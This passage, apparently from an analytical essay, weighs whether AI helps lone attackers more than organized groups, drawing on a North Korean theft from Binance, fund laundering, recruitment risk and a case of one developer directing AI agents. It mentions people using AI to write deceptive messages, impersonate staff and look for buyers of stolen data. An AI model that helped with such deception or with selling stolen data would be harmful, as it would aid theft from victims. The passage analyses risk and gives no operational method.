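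The attack took patience, and somebody had to pay to support the hackers for about five months before they earned anything from it. They could also fail and try again. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and the June attempt failed in the sense that Binance caught it. In the five-step example, a second try at each step would raise the amateur's chance from 1.0% to 10.7% without AI, a bigger gain than AI gave by doubling the odds. This assumes that a failed try doesn't lead to the amateur's arrest or use up all the money.

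The thieves also needed inside access, because only a limited number of Binance's engineers could reach the wallets directly. They got it by deceiving employees. An amateur could try the same thing, and AI makes it easier to write convincing messages in any language. Some lone attackers don't need to deceive anyone because they already have access through their jobs. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters could use his employer's laboratory, and no amount of advice would have given an outsider that access.

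Computing power is less of an obstacle, but access to it is still unequal. Kimi K3, the only freely downloadable model that matched the best humans on both of Doria and colleagues' programs, needs large-scale specialized hardware. The models they tested that fit on a single graphics processor did worse. An amateur can rent access to a large model cheaply, but the hosting company then has a record of the account and perhaps of what it was used for.

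A lone attacker can have an advantage in secrecy, because every additional member of a group is someone who might talk. But a group that works for a government has less to fear from discovery. The FBI publicly named TraderTraitor within days. Being named would normally end an amateur's career, but it may make little difference to people under a state's protection.

The largest difference is probably in what happened after the theft. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the stolen funds passed through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. Tom Robinson of the security company Elliptic thought this was ordinary automation supervised by people, not the work of an AI agent. Michael Barnhart, who has tracked North Korean hackers for years, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen money to Chinese launderers at once, for a lump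 sum or a percentage. This arrangement is valuable because the launderers then bear the risk of the money being frozen, and Binance says that about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, was frozen.

An amateur who stole $6.3 billion would have no such buyers and might well lose most of it. The person who attacked South Korean banks had the same problem on a much smaller scale, and apparently had to ask an AI model where to sell stolen data.

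Autonomous attack tools became freely available in 2026, but North Korea still accounts for almost 90% of the money lost to cryptocurrency hacks that year, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis that Greig reports. However, the Binance theft probably accounts for most of that share. Because the figure measures money, thousands of amateurs could each have stolen a few hundred dollars without noticeably changing it.

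Organized groups have less of an advantage in attacks that aren't meant to make money, because someone who wants to kill people or shut down a hospital's computers has no money to launder. Such an attacker also doesn't need to get away with it, as was the case in the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks. Evidence from theft may therefore overstate how much organization matters for violence and sabotage.

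### Replacing the organization itself

Landymore reports that the engineer's follow-up interview took place over text, so one person with a chatbot could have played the project director, the HR representative and the CEO, and kept their stories consistent. This is a small example of how AI might substitute for colleagues as well as skill.

Whether a lone person gains the most from AI depends on how much work the job requires. Suppose a job needs the work of eight people before some deadline, and AI triples what each person can do. A team of ten could already do the job without AI. With AI, a lone person does the work of three and still fails, while a team of four does the work of twelve and succeeds for the first time, so small groups gain the most in this case. A lone person could do the job only if AI multiplied each person's work by eight or more.

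Legitimate software development offers a little evidence on how large the multiplier is. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) is a case study of a developer who used AI to do the work of a small team on a large company's existing software. It notes that nearly all research on AI and programmers covers one person with one assistant, and that few studies cover one person directing a team of AI agents. A single success can't show how often this works, and the developer had an employer who supplied the systems, the money and the goals.

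People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. The same case study cites a randomized trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower on their own projects, although they believed it had sped them up. The tools have improved since then, but the finding is still a reason to distrust claims by attackers and developers that AI lets them do the work of ten people.

Computer crime provides better examples of one person doing a team's work, such as the extortionist Anthropic described and the lone French-speaking hacktivist. But both may have been fairly capable already, and both used AI for work done entirely on a computer. There are no comparable examples for physical jobs that need several people or people in several places.

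AI could also help strangers work together. It can translate between them, divide up a project, keep track of who has done what and answer newcomers' questions, all of which loose networks usually do badly. No public case clearly shows a model recruiting and directing strangers for an attack. The closest is again the case of the attacker on South Korean banks, who wanted a model's help to find buyers. Strangers in online firearms communities have divided up difficult technical work, but they did so without AI and mostly in the open.

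Most criminals who don't know each other probably fail to cooperate because of distrust rather than difficulty coordinating. If each recruit has a 5% chance of being an informer or going to the police, someone who recruits nine others has about a 63% chance of avoiding all such people (0.95^9). Even a flawless plan from an AI model wouldn't change those odds. The model can't verify that a recruit is trustworthy, and an undercover officer can also use a chatbot to sound convincing.

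Someone who uses nine AI agents instead of nine recruits avoids this risk. That may be the strongest reason to expect AI to help loners more than it helps loose networks, at least in computing. But if the agents run on a commercial service, one company has a record of the whole operation and can close the account partway through, as Anthropic has done with many of the people described in its reports.
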